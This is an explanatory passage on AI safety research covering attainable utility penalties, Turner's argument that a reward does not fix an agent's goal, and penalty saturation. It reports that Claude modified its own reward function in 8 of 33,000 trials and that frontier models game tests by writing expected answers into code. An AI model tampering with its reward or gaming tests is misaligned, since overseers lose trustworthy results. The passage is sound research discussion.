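Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually train AI systems for a limited time and then deploy them with fixed parameters. Such a system does not explicitly maximize its training objective while it is running. Marklund and colleagues leave it to future research to determine when such a system is safe.

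In 2022 Turner raised a more basic objection to reasoning from rewards to behavior, arguing that a reward function does not specify the goal of the agent it trains. He later added a warning to his post about superhuman AUP agents, saying that the post treated reward functions as goals and that this misconception can seriously damage a reader's understanding of AI.

His argument concerns common training methods such as PPO, the algorithm used in SafeLife. In these methods, a reward strengthens whatever processes in the model led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of noticing trash, picking it up and throwing it away. The robot may come to pursue clean floors without wanting anyone to press the button.

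If Turner is right, the calculations about the vase do not directly predict what a trained model will do. They assume that the agent compares its options and chooses the one with the highest reward after the penalty. A trained model may instead act on habits it formed when its abilities were different. If it learned to walk around vases before it could replace them, it might still walk around them once it can.

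Saturation would still affect training. If the model can already replace a vase in one step, breaking one reduces its reward only slightly, so training does little to build a habit of avoiding vases. The formula shows how weak this effect is, but not how the model will behave after training. The model is also less likely to exploit some of the loopholes in AUP, since an agent would build a machine to hold its measured abilities constant only if it were actively trying to keep its penalty low.

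Turner had not taken into account in 2022 that language models read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, and he now considers it more likely that a model will pursue reward for its own sake. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce this behavior spontaneously. He cited an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gradually encouraged the company's model, Claude, to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner says frontier models often find unintended ways to score well, such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program, but he distinguishes this from pursuing reward for its own sake.

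The agents in the study of favors learned about their penalty by reading a description of it. A language model prompted to preserve its attainable utility might conclude that it should leave the vase alone, or it might reason that it could easily buy another one. The saturation argument applies most directly to a system that calculates the penalty as it runs and uses the result to choose its actions, as the nine-step planner did in the gridworlds.
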